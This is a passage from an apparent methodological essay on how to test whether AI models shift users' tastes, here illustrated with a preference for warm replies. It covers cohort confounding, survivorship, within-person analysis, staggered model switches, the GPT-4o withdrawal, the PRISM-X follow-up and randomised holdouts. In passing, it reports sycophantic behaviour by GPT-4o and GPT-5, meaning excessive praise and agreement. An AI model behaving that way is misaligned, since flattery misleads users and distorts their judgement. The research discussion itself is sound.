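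Overall, average comment length fell by a fifth between 2007 and 2014, even though comments within each cohort were getting longer, because people in later cohorts tended to write shorter comments and far outnumbered the veterans. Overall ratings could mislead a company in the same way. If its user base is growing quickly, the overall share of votes for warm replies could fall even as every existing cohort comes to like warmth more.

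The study's yearly averages show how much a comparison by tenure could exaggerate the effect of using Reddit. In 2014, people who had joined in 2008 wrote comments 30% longer than those of people who had just joined. But in their own first year, the 2008 group had already written comments about 13% longer than the 2014 newcomers did. Their comments grew another 16% over the next six years. Whether being on Reddit caused even that increase is uncertain, because Reddit itself changed over the same period.

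### Tenure, sign-up date and calendar time

If a company follows one cohort for six months, the users' tenure and the calendar date both advance by six months. If it compares two cohorts on the same day, they differ in both tenure and when they joined. Demographers have the same difficulty separating the effects of age, birth year and the current year. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification* describes cohort effects as often reflecting formative experiences shared by a generation. For users of an assistant, these might include the first model they used.

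The difficulty arises because

tenure = today's date − sign-up date

so anyone who knows two of these also knows the third. Here are invented results for four cohorts. To keep departures out of it, suppose that nobody has left.

| Signed up in | Chose warm when asked in July | Chose warm when asked in October |
|---|---|---|
| January | 67% | 73% |
| April | 61% | 67% |
| July | 55% | 61% |
| October | not yet signed up | 55% |

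Two different explanations fit every number in the table. The more obvious one is that everyone starts at 55% and each month of use adds two points. The other is that use has no effect. Taste in the whole population, among users and non-users alike, could be moving towards warmth by two points a month, while each month's new users are two points less fond of warmth than the previous month's would be if asked on the same day. These two trends would cancel out among newcomers, so the July and October newcomers would both choose the warm reply 55% of the time.

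In general, suppose each month of tenure adds *a* points, each month on the calendar adds *p*, and signing up one month later adds *c*. Now increase *a* by any amount *s*, reduce *p* by *s* and increase *c* by *s*. The prediction for each person changes by

s × (today's date − sign-up date) − s × today's date + s × sign-up date = 0

so no amount of data of this kind can favour one set of values over the other. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* derives the same result for age, period and birth cohort. Each comparison that the company could make measures a combination of two effects:

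| Comparison | What it measures | In the example, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term users and newcomers on the same day | *a* − *c* | 2 points |
| One cohort on two dates | *a* + *p* | 2 points |
| Newcomers now and newcomers earlier | *p* + *c* | 0 points |

Three measurements are not enough to find the three unknowns here, because the change among newcomers always equals the change within one cohort minus the same-day gap, so measuring it adds no new information. For the same reason, comparing stayers with their own first week solves only part of the problem. It removes the effect of departures, but the result still includes any change in the wider culture.

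To separate the effects, the investigator has to assume something about at least one of them. An investigator who simply compares newcomers with long-term users is already assuming that sign-up date makes no difference (*c* = 0). *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends*, discussing autism research, points out that leaving a variable out of such an analysis amounts to assuming that its effect is zero. It also describes a case in which researchers added an assumption to separate the three effects, and a critic showed that their method could just as easily have produced the opposite conclusion.

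The assumption therefore needs support from outside the data. Gelman (2009), in *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses*, agrees that no general solution is possible, but he argues that some sets of values make more sense than others. In his example, each calendar year makes American voters 1% more likely to be Democrats, each year of age makes them 1% more likely to be Republicans, and each birth cohort is 1% more Republican than the one before. These three trends would cancel exactly, so no survey could detect them. Gelman doubts that such a combination means much politically, and would rather assume that the trend over calendar time is small.

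The investigator could object to the second reading of the assistant's figures in the same way, because it requires the public's growing taste for warmth to offset the decline across new cohorts exactly. Mixtures are harder to dismiss. If *a* = 1, *p* = 1 and *c* = −1, the table is the same, but use of the assistant accounts for only half of the apparent effect.

An analysis can give a range instead of a single number. Suppose surveys of people who don't use the assistant suggest that public taste is moving towards warmth by 0 to 0.5 points a month. Since *a* + *p* = 2 in the example, each month of use must add 1.5 to 2 points, or 9 to 12 points over six months. That range would support the claim that the assistant changes tastes. If public taste could be moving by up to 2 points a month, the range would include zero effect.

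Sudden changes are easier to attribute to a cause than steady ones, because only the straight-line parts of the three effects can be substituted for one another. If every cohort moves five points towards warmth in the week a new model comes out, the cause is probably something that happened that week. If each cohort's taste changes quickly in its first month of use and slowly afterwards, that bend is evidence that tenure matters. The investigator should therefore plot each cohort separately and look for jumps and bends before fitting straight lines.

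A company with many monthly cohorts can also make its comparison more precise. Simionato and colleagues compare people who have been in an experiment for a given number of days with people who have just entered it. They repeat this for every pair of entry dates and give more weight to the more precise results. In their simulations, the margins of error were half as wide as those from an established method that uses only the first group of entrants as its long-exposed group. But they had assigned entry dates at random, so early and late entrants were alike by design. People choose when to sign up for an assistant, so early and late users may differ. Combining dozens of cohorts would give the company a very precise estimate of *a* − *c*, but it still could not tell how much of that estimate was *a*.

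### Anthropic's comparison by tenure

The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, found the success gap mentioned earlier between people who had signed up at least six months before and everyone else. This edition covers one week of conversations in February 2026. The gap fell from about five points to three when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow task, so long-term users' choice of tasks seems to explain part of their advantage. It was about four points when Anthropic also held the model, type of use and country fixed. The whole gap is therefore unlikely to come from, say, long-term users picking a more capable model.

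They can't account for traits that Anthropic didn't record, or for people who had left. Anthropic acknowledges both problems, noting that the long-term users selected themselves and that it couldn't observe people who had signed up a year earlier and since stopped using Claude. The worked example gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If half of those who signed up left within six months, and the leavers had started out eight points less successful than the stayers, their departure could produce a four-point gap. A difference of that size is plausible, because people whose first conversations go badly have a good reason to leave.

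All the conversations also come from a single week, so the two groups signed up at different times. The gap between them therefore combines the effect of tenure with whatever else made earlier cohorts different. Anthropic expects to be able to separate these explanations better over time. Later samples would let it follow each cohort, though it would then have to separate the effect of tenure from the effects of newer models and changing habits.

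Anthropic's low-tenure group contains everyone who signed up less than six months before, so it includes both people who joined five months ago and people who joined the previous day. If people improve steadily, the gap between the low-tenure and high-tenure groups will be smaller than the gap between true newcomers and long-term users. Tenure also measures time since sign-up, not how much someone used the assistant, so the high-tenure group can include someone who joined a year ago and has come back only twice.

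A long-term user of an assistant can also look like a newcomer if she opens a second account. Dmitriev and colleagues include a similar problem for websites, "cookie stability", in their list of pitfalls. A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser, and someone who deletes it will look like a new visitor. If a fifth of the apparent newcomers in the earlier example were long-term users who chose the warm reply 67.5% of the time, the newcomers' average would rise from 55% to 57.5%, and the gap would shrink from 12.5 points to 10.

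The measure of success relies on Claude's own assessment. It comes from a January 2026 report for which Anthropic asked Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts. Using one judge for everybody is better than using people's own ratings, because some users are harder to please than others. But long-term users may state their goals more clearly, which could make it easier for Claude to recognise that it has met them, even if a newcomer was just as satisfied.

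More importantly, the gap measures success, not preference. Nora might come to prefer warmer replies that are no more useful to her, and her success rate would stay the same. The gap therefore isn't evidence for or against induced preferences.

The result is easy to overstate, even as a finding about success. Anthropic called it consistent with people learning through use, but named self-selection and survivorship as alternative explanations. The Decoder reported the same figures under the heading "AI skill improves with practice". That may well be true, but to establish it Anthropic would need to know how well the long-term users did when they started and what happened to the others who joined at the same time.

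A company could make a similar comparison for taste. In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their recent sessions, using methods meant to protect their privacy. The questions were about work, but a company could add a probe set to a survey like this and record when each person signed up. Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions over a few weeks, to get a more reliable picture of each person's usage. A comparison by tenure would need to change that rule, which would remove many of the people who were losing interest and so make survivorship worse.

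### A checklist for judging a tenure claim

These questions apply to any claim that long-term users have different tastes because of the assistant.

- **Did both groups judge the same replies?** Thumbs-up rates from people's own conversations don't meet this condition.
- **What did the study measure?** Success, satisfaction, time spent and number of messages can all change while preferences between two replies stay the same.
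- **Who counts as a newcomer?** Look for the cut-off, and for any check on second accounts and on earlier use of rival assistants. A newcomer who spent last year with a similar chatbot is a poor stand-in for someone with no exposure.
- **How did the investigator find the participants?** An invitation that appears in the assistant for one week will reach almost every daily user and only some of those who visit once a month. Drawing names from the list of accounts avoids this, provided that infrequent users also reply.
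- **What share of the original cohort is still there?** Divide the gap by the share who left. If the result is a believable difference between leavers and stayers, survivorship could explain the whole gap.
- **Are there first-week judgements?** The study should compare stayers with their own first week, and stayers' first-week answers with leavers'. If it has answers only from stayers, it can measure their change but not how departures altered the mix.
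- **Did the groups differ in work, age or reasons for signing up?** Check whether the gap survives reweighting, and how much wider the margin of error becomes.
- **What does the study assume about sign-up date and calendar time?** If it doesn't mention them, it has probably assumed that one of them has no effect. Ask what outside evidence supports that, and how large the ignored trend would have to be to cancel the result.
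- **When did the model last change?** Soon after a release, the long-term users are still mostly people whom the previous model kept. A second comparison some months later, with each cohort shown separately, would reveal whether the gap was an effect of the changeover.

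## Recording exposure and following the same people

Of two people who have used the assistant for the same length of time, one may have had 5 conversations and the other 500. They may also have used different models, and one may have told the assistant to skip the pleasantries. If the company records the replies each person received, it can look for changes in each person's judgements as their exposure grows, instead of comparing different people.

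### What the record should contain

| Entry | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version behind each reply | One name can cover several versions |
| Date and time | Shows whether a judgement came before or after an exposure |
| Number of conversations and replies | Measures how much each person has used the assistant |
| Warmth, length, agreement and formatting of the replies | Users of one model can see very different styles |
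| Memory and custom instructions | A user may have asked for the style she received |
| Experiment assignments | Identifies exposure that chance decided, not the user |
| Use of other assistants, from a survey | The company's logs cover only its own product |

A model's name isn't enough to show what a user was exposed to. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the version OpenAI restored in its place were both called GPT-4o. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Someone who chose GPT-4o for its warmth might therefore have received another model's replies when warmth mattered most to her. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot behaviour, found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 had changed dramatically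 between mid-August and early October 2025, even though the researchers accessed them through the same interface.

The company should score replies for warmth and other traits soon after sending them, because it may not be able to recreate them later. According to Wu, the most recent fixed version of GPT-4o available to outside developers dates from November 2024, and OpenAI has removed the later version that kept changing. So outside researchers can no longer generate new replies from the model that people were using in the summer of 2025.

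The record should include every reply a user saw, whether or not she rated it. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2023) examined MovieLens, a website that recommends films and collects ratings of them. A new user has to rate 15 films from a small pool of mostly well-known titles before the site opens its full catalogue to her. Of the films that users rated in either their first 15 ratings or their next 15, only about 40% appeared in both sets. A researcher who knew only the ratings might mistake this change in what the site offered for a change in taste. Similarly, a user's thumbs-up for an assistant's warm reply is weaker evidence that she prefers warmth if she has never seen a plain reply.

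Custom instructions make the record harder to interpret. OpenAI now lets ChatGPT users pick a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. If Nora turns the warmth up, her later exposure partly reflects her taste. The company should record when she changed the setting, so an investigator can separate the warmth she received by default from the warmth she requested.

### Privacy and errors

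Someone's full conversation history is highly sensitive, and the comparison doesn't need most of it. The company can keep the counts, dates and trait scores, and delete the text. It can record that Nora asked for short replies without storing the instructions in which she also mentioned her health. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) took similar precautions in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, their study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Software removed personal details from the conversations, anonymous codes replaced names, and every published figure covered more than 200 people. A company that wants to link survey answers to usage should also ask permission, then check whether usage differs between people who agree and people who refuse.

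An account doesn't always correspond to one person. Suppose two flatmates share an account and hold 100 conversations each. Whichever of them judges the probe set will be recorded as having held 200. If every account were like this, the estimated effect of each conversation would be half the true effect. Hicke and Tomlinson faced a worse version of the problem in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that identifies users only by a scrambled form of their internet address. They discarded addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations. The 3,099 discarded addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations.

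Use of other assistants can also hide an effect. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults reported using AI daily. Suppose the reference history is "no use of any assistant", and months with a warm assistant raise the share of people choosing warm replies from 55% to 65%. If 30% of the people the company counts as unexposed have spent those months using an equally warm rival, their group will choose the warm reply 58% of the time, and the gap will be seven points instead of ten. A survey can identify many of these people, but few will remember how much they used a rival's product months earlier.

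### Comparing people with themselves

Suppose Nora picks the warm reply in 11 of 20 pairs in January and in 13 in June, after 100 conversations with the assistant. A friend who has always liked plain replies goes from 6 to 8, also after 100 conversations. They are five pairs apart in both months, but each has gone up by two. A colleague who didn't use the assistant goes from 10 to 11, which suggests that one pair of each two-pair increase came from something that affected everybody. With only three people, any of these changes could be chance, but a company can average over thousands.

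This is within-person analysis. A common form is

share choosing warm = αᵢ + γₜ + βEᵢₜ + error

where αᵢ is a constant for each person, γₜ is a constant for each date, and Eᵢₜ is the person's exposure by that date. β is the change in taste that goes with one more unit of exposure. Because αᵢ stays the same, it drops out when the analysis compares Nora in June with Nora in January. Her age, her upbringing and any long-standing fondness for warmth drop out with it, even if nobody recorded them.

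Comparing the same people over time gave Hicke and Tomlinson very different results from comparing different people. They followed about 12,000 Copilot users from April to September 2024. People who used it on more days wrote more complex messages and brought it more professional tasks. These heavy users had been different from early on, so practice alone doesn't explain the pattern. Between the first and last quarters of each person's active days, message complexity rose by only 6–10%, and the share of completed tasks by 0–2%. The differences between heavy and light users were about ten times larger. The study didn't measure users' tastes in replies, though, which may be less stable than their habits in using an assistant.

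The method assumes that everything unrecorded is the sum of a constant for each person and a constant for each date, as *Causal Inference in Longitudinal Data under Unknown Interference* (2021) explains. This is demanding because it rules out unrecorded changes that affect one person at one time. For *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep up with changing preferences, researchers surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and found that about 17.5% of life events changed someone's preferences. If Nora starts a stressful job in April, she may use the assistant more and also want more sympathy from it. The analysis would then attribute the change in what she wants to the extra use.

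Repeated use can also change people's opinions whatever the style of the replies. In every condition of *Tailored to you*, participants came to feel closer to the chatbot over successive sessions and to find it more competent and useful. A company that followed only the users of its warm model could easily credit warmth with a change that a plain model would also have produced.

Effects that last after people stop using the assistant cause a different error. Suppose Nora's group chooses the warm reply 55% of the time for three months before using the assistant, 65% during three months of use, and still 65% for three months after stopping. The assistant has raised the share by ten points. But comparing the months with use to the months without it would give an effect of only five points, because the months without use average 60%. *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects* (2020) proves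 that this kind of estimate is biased when effects carry over and people's exposure tends to persist. Measuring E as total exposure to date would avoid the error in this example, but the company can do that only if its record goes back to when people first used the assistant.

### When liking leads to use

A dose-response pattern, in which people with more exposure show a larger change, can appear even when the assistant has no effect, because people who like its style use it more. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than it often seems.

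In this invented example, a warm assistant has 300 users in three groups of 100. Their tastes change between January and June for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as a new job or a break-up, and they then adjust how much they use it.

| Group | Chose warm in January | Chose warm in June | Conversations in January | Conversations in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went off warmth | 55% | 45% | 10 | 5 |
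| Stayed the same | 55% | 55% | 10 | 10 |
| Grew fonder of warmth | 55% | 65% | 10 | 20 |

In this example, a taste for warm replies led people to use the assistant more, but the data also fit the theory that use created the taste. An investigator who sees only June will find that people with 5, 10 and 20 conversations a month choose the warm reply 45%, 55% and 65% of the time. Comparing people with themselves doesn't help, because those who increased their use moved ten percentage points towards warmth, those who cut back moved ten points away, and those whose use stayed the same didn't change. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) warns more generally that comparing people with themselves can mislead when past outcomes affect current exposure.

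More frequent measurements would help. If the company showed people a few pairs every month, it might see their taste change in March and their use follow in April. A cross-lagged analysis is a formal version of this check. It predicts this month's taste from last month's use, holding last month's taste fixed, and this month's use from last month's taste, holding last month's use fixed. Kirk and colleagues applied the technique to the turns of individual conversations, where a language model had scored both the user and the assistant from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, meaning excessive praise and agreement. A one-point higher score for the assistant predicted a user score 0.057 points higher on the next turn, while a one-point higher score for the user predicted an assistant score 0.151 points higher, so the user's score was the stronger predictor.

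The order of events still can't show whether the assistant changed Nora's taste. Her new job could increase her use in March and change her taste in April, without either affecting the other. The investigator needs some exposure that didn't depend on her taste or circumstances.

### Switching some users before others

Companies often release a model to some users before others. Suppose one group gets a warmer model in March and another in June, and both judge the same pairs three times.

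| Group | February | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched in March | 55% | 63% | 69% |
| Switched in June | 57% | 60% | 68% |

Between February and May, the first group moves eight points towards warmth and the second moves three. The second group still has the old model, so its three points are an estimate of how far the first group would have moved without the switch. The remaining five points are the estimated effect of about two months with the new model instead of the old one. The groups can start from different levels, but this estimate assumes that both would have moved by the same amount without the switch. Several rounds of judgements before March would show whether they were already changing at different rates.

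By August the second group has also switched, so it can no longer show what would have happened without the new model. The first group can't show this either, because its taste is still adjusting. Between May and August the second group moves eight points and the first moves six. Subtracting one from the other gives an effect of two points, even though the same two months of exposure had produced five in the first group. *Large Scale Longitudinal Experiments* (2024) describes a regression that avoids mixing the groups' effects in this way by estimating a separate effect in each period for each group of people who switched on the same date.

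If the company assigns the groups at random, they differ only by chance. If it releases the model first to one country or to paying customers, the investigator has to argue that the groups would have changed in parallel without the release. If it gives the model to everyone at once, none of its own users are left as a comparison group. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) faced this problem because OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to all users. The study compared 945 households that used ChatGPT with 429 that used Google's Gemini and had never used ChatGPT. It found no sign that the two groups' use of ChatGPT or ordinary search had been diverging before the release. Gemini users would be a weaker comparison in a study of taste, because they chose a different assistant and have been reading its replies.

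The design fails when users choose when to switch. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) looked at 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 once it became available. The wording of their requests had settled into a narrow range, and after the move it became about as varied as a typical beginner's. The new model may have prompted them to experiment, or they may have tried it because they already wanted to experiment. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, found that software developers who switched to a new Claude model already differed from those who didn't. In the week before the switch, 23.5% of their proposed code changes went to projects where they had no formal role, compared with 11.7% for developers who didn't switch. Hua therefore treats the results of these upgrades as associations only.

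Hua's main analysis uses a forced switch between models. On 12 June 2026 a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users fell back on an older model, Opus 4.8. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of code changes that projects accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so there may have been no effect. This outcome doesn't measure taste, but a company could combine the same design with a probe set.

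Two facts would complicate the analysis. Fable 5 had been out for only three days before the suspension, which is very little time to form a preference for it. And when access returned, the same developers used it for just 26.9% of their code changes, down from 82.3% before. They had no choice about losing access but could choose whether to go back, so an investigator should keep everyone who regained access in the analysis, whether or not they used it.

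### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The best-known forced switch began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count. According to release notes quoted in Willison (2025), *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, old GPT-4o chats would reopen in GPT-5. Each account lost the older models as soon as it received GPT-5. The next day, after the protests described earlier, OpenAI promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it back.

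The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 looks at first like a promising natural experiment, an event outside the investigator's control that changes people's exposure much as a trial would. Users didn't pick the date, and their assistant's style changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, although it still showed some sycophantic behaviour on almost every turn. Accounts also switched at slightly different times, and after 12 August only paying users could choose GPT-4o.

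Neither of those differences is much use. The release was spread over days, but a taste may take weeks to change. Free and paying users differ in how much they use ChatGPT and what they want from it, and the paying users who went back to GPT-4o were presumably those who liked it most. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in ability as well as warmth, and the protest may have affected how people felt about both models.

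The public evidence comes mostly from the protesters. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August that used the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai cautions that they may not represent users who said nothing in public. Wu's collection of 61,846 posts, which runs to March 2026, also includes only people who used the hashtag. Many of them said they valued what they had built up with GPT-4o over long use, but the posts don't record what they liked before they used it.

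OpenAI's own figure is no more informative. In January 2026 it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This doesn't show that the taste had faded. Free users hadn't been able to choose GPT-4o since August, and some paying users may have switched because later models had become warm enough for them.

OpenAI could have learned much more with a probe set and the right records. It would have needed to record when each account lost GPT-4o, whether it had set the order at random, and who later went back to GPT-4o or left for a rival. It would also have needed each person's earlier exposure, including how warm the replies they received had been and how often they had used other models. A random sample of light and heavy users would have judged the same pairs shortly before the release and again one, four and twelve weeks after it, with former users included so that departures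 didn't distort the result. Without such records, researchers may have to rely on data like that in *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), which matched reviews of the chatbot app Character AI to the version available when each appeared. It didn't follow individuals, so different people may have reviewed each version.

Suppose OpenAI had all this, and that before GPT-5's release heavy users of GPT-4o chose the warm reply 70% of the time and light users 55%. If heavy users who stayed on GPT-5 fell to 62% over twelve weeks while light users remained at 55%, part of the heavy users' liking for warmth had probably depended on continued exposure to GPT-4o. If they stayed at 70%, they might always have liked warmth, or GPT-4o might have changed their taste permanently. To distinguish between these, OpenAI would need their judgements from before they first used GPT-4o, which for most of them means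 before May 2024.

### A follow-up after 22 months

One study did question people before most of them were regular users. In November 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave, then rated models' replies for a dataset called PRISM. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, for a follow-up called PRISM-X.

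Their use of AI had grown enormously.

| Among the 530 who returned | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used language models daily | 5.3% | 32.3% |
| Had never used one | 19.4% | 2.1% |
| Called themselves "very familiar" with them | 25.3% | 49.4% |

Of the participants, 76% used language models more often than before, and 4% less often. Yet when the researchers showed them what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. When offered the chance to edit it, 46.8% did, changing 121 characters on average. The researchers also had a language model pick out the individual wishes in each statement and sorted them into 20 groups. Only requests for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

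This is good evidence that people's stated principles can stay the same despite a large increase in exposure, but much weaker evidence that their choices between replies do. Someone who asked for an honest and friendly assistant in 2023 can still endorse that description in 2025 even if they now prefer warm replies to the plain ones they used to choose, since both can be honest and friendly.

Showing people their old answers also encourages agreement, because it is easier to approve a reasonable paragraph they wrote than to notice that they would now write a different one. In the study, 248 people edited their statements but only 42 had not agreed with them, so at least 206 people endorsed their old answer and then changed it. This suggests that agreement was a loose standard, although some of the edits only tidied the wording. A stricter test would have asked people to write a new statement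 before they saw the old one.

The rise in demand for personalised guidance may come from the session itself rather than from two years of using AI. Participants reviewed their statements at the end of the session, after repeatedly judging which of four models seemed to know their preferences, and that task could have made them think about personalisation.

The 530 were also the 35% of the original 1,500 who chose to come back. They resembled the full group in gender, education and religion but were somewhat older, with 14.9% under 25 compared with 19.8% originally. Similar backgrounds don't guarantee similar feelings about AI, and people who had come to dislike it may have been less willing to spend an hour talking to chatbots. There was also no unexposed group to compare them with. By 2025, only about 11 of the 530 had never used a language model, and they presumably had their own reasons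 for not using one.

PRISM-X includes one indirect test of whether participants' preferences between replies lasted. Two of its four models were trained on the 2023 ratings, and participants chose among the models' first replies without knowing which model wrote which. They picked the model trained on everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time and the one also tailored to their own ratings 31.8% of the time, compared with 22% for the same underlying model without this training. So preferences from 2023 still predicted choices in 2025 to some extent. Part of the advantage came from the trained models' longer replies, but the tailored model kept a lead after the researchers adjusted for length. A preference could still predict choices in this way after shifting by ten points.

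The 2025 participants talked to new models and didn't judge the 2023 replies again. The original dataset contains 68,371 ratings, so a future follow-up could show people some of the same replies, with their old scores hidden. It would also need a baseline group who judged the replies again after a few days, because people's judgements can be inconsistent even over a short time. Within a single PRISM-X trial, the model a person scored highest was the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. If judgements changed more over 22 months than over a few days, the investigator would know that tastes had changed, but would still need people with less exposure to AI to find out whether AI had caused the change.

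## Keeping a randomly chosen group away from the model

A follow-up like PRISM-X lacks a group of people who were less exposed to the model. A holdout provides one, chosen at random. A company that runs a holdout has to choose what to withhold, keep withholding it for months, and get answers from enough people in both groups.

### What to withhold

The holdout group can go without the assistant, stay on the previous model, or use the new model with one trait removed. Suppose 65% of people choose the warm reply after six months with the new model. The conclusion about whether the model created that preference depends on which type of holdout they are compared with.

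| What the holdout uses for six months | Holdout members choosing warm | Gap | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 55% | 10 points | Using the assistant at all |
| The previous model | 62% | 3 points | Using the new model instead of the old one |
| The new model, with plain replies | 56% | 9 points | The warmth of the replies |

The holdout group is the baseline because it is the only group that has not used this assistant. It is the hardest group to maintain because people who sign up for an assistant want one, and many will go to a rival if the company turns them away. Maintaining a holdout group is easier when a company adds an assistant to a product people already use. For example, an email service could leave its new assistant switched off for some customers, few of whom would have asked for it.

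People who stay on the previous model still spend the six months reading an assistant's replies, and if those are warm too, they may acquire the same taste. A company that treated the 3-point gap as the assistant's whole effect would miss seven of the ten points. The gap could even be zero if both models had increased people's liking for warmth by the same amount.

Removing one trait from the assistant shows whether that trait created the preference. The plain version has to match the ordinary one in accuracy and length, for the same reasons that replies in a probe set have to match. If people use the plain version less because they find it dull, the gap between the groups will also include the effect of using the assistant less.

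### The holdouts at Facebook and Twitter

Facebook has run a holdout since 2013 in which a random 0.5% of its users see no ads in their newsfeeds. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) studied it in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. In 2022 they offered users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and told them that some of those who accepted would really receive the offer. From 53,083 answers, they estimated that the median user would want $31.95 in the ad-free group and $31.04 in the group with ads. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study would probably have detected one of $3.18 or more. But people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so a company that looked only at time spent could have concluded that ads made Facebook less valuable to its users.

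Each group put a price on its own version of Facebook, so the comparison combines the direct effect of seeing ads now with any change in taste that years of ads had produced. To measure any change in taste alone, the researchers would have had to show both groups the same newsfeeds, some with ads and some without, and ask which they preferred.

Twitter set up its holdout in 2016, when it began ranking the posts in users' timelines by predicted interest. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared a random 1% of accounts, which kept the old timeline with the newest posts first, with another 4% that had the ranked one. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking increased the reach of the main right-wing party's politicians more than that of their left-wing counterparts. In Canada the increases were 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for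 the Liberals. The study measured what people saw and didn't test whether their tastes had changed.

Twitter did not train its ranking models on the holdout's data, although it did use that data to check their predictions. An AI company would benefit from keeping its holdout's ratings separate in the same way, because it could then train a reward model on them and compare it with the one it trains on everyone else's.

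Two web searches about OpenAI, and one search of research preprints posted since June 2025, found no published holdout that measured users' preferences between replies. The searches didn't cover other developers by name, and a company could have run such an experiment without publishing it. Assistant developers do run randomised tests. OpenAI tries promising models on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. That can show how people react to a new model. To show how months with the model change what people like, the company would have to keep the groups apart for that long and give them the same replies to judge.

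The nearest published experiment is in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). In its laboratory studies, people who shared their feelings with an AI system became more likely to choose AI over a human the next time. The researchers then ran a month-long study with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI system every day. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal matters, other matters, or whatever they liked, to see how this affected later preferences. A person can increasingly prefer AI over human company without any change in the kind of reply they like.

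### Setting up the groups

The company should assign people to groups when they sign up, before the assistant can influence them or drive them away. Facebook's system scrambles each new user's ID into a number that places her in one group or the other for as long as she has the account. If everyone judges a few pairs on their first day, the company can check whether the groups started out alike.

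A company should decide in advance how long the holdout will last and when to survey people. If it checks the results every week and stops at the first significant gap, it will often stop because of a chance fluctuation. Facebook's holdout has no end date and continually takes in new users, so some of those surveyed had been in it for little more than a month and others for nearly nine years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore divided people into thirds by tenure, and found no significant difference between the groups in any third.

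Everyone should then judge the same probe set. Comparing everyday ratings could make even a better model look worse, as Li shows with an invented example. Two models each have 100 users, who begin by asking for a routine email. Both models write a usable draft 90% of the time, but the better model's drafts are often excellent, so most of its users go on to ask for something difficult. The better model succeeds on 72% of second requests and the weaker model on 83%, because most of the weaker model's users stick to routine emails. The better model has the lower success rate even though it is at least as good at both kinds of task. Users on a new model could likewise give fewer thumbs-ups than a holdout group on the old one because they had started asking for harder things.

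Some members of the holdout will get access to the withheld model, through a second account or a technical error. The company should record each breach but still count the person in her randomly assigned group. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Twitter's researchers followed the same principle. Some people with ranked timelines could switch back to newest-first, but the researchers still counted them in the ranked group.

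Dropping the people who broke the rules by using the assistant would undo the random assignment. Suppose 1,000 people are in a holdout without the assistant, and 55% of them choose the warm reply at the start. Over the next six months, 200 of them find a way to use the assistant, and the share of those 200 choosing the warm reply rises from 80% to 90%. The other 800 stay at 49%, so dropping the 200 would make the holdout appear to fall from 55% to 49%.

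| Analysis | Holdout | Main group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone as assigned | 57% | 65% | 8 points |
| Drop the 200 who used the assistant | 49% | 65% | 16 points |

The true effect in this example is ten points. Counting everyone as assigned gives eight points, which is slightly low because a fifth of the holdout also used the assistant. Dropping those 200 people gives a much less accurate estimate, because the people who remain liked warmth less from the start. The company can correct the eight-point estimate by dividing it by the difference between the two groups in the share of people who used the assistant, which gives 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 points. This correction assumes that being in the holdout affects taste only through use of the assistant, and that the 200 used it as much as the main group did.

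### How many people it takes

A small shift in taste can matter for training. If the share choosing the warm reply rises from 55% to 57%, warmth's lead in a reward model rises from 0.20 to 0.28, or by 40%. Detecting a shift of two percentage points takes far more people than a company might expect.

Investigators usually want an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap if the shift is real, and only a 5% chance if there is no shift (80% power at the 5% level). For that, the shift has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, a measure of how much the gap would typically vary by chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same multiple to calculate their $3.18.

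For a shift of two points, the standard error can therefore be at most 2 ÷ 2.8 = 0.71 points. With one judgement from each person and equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

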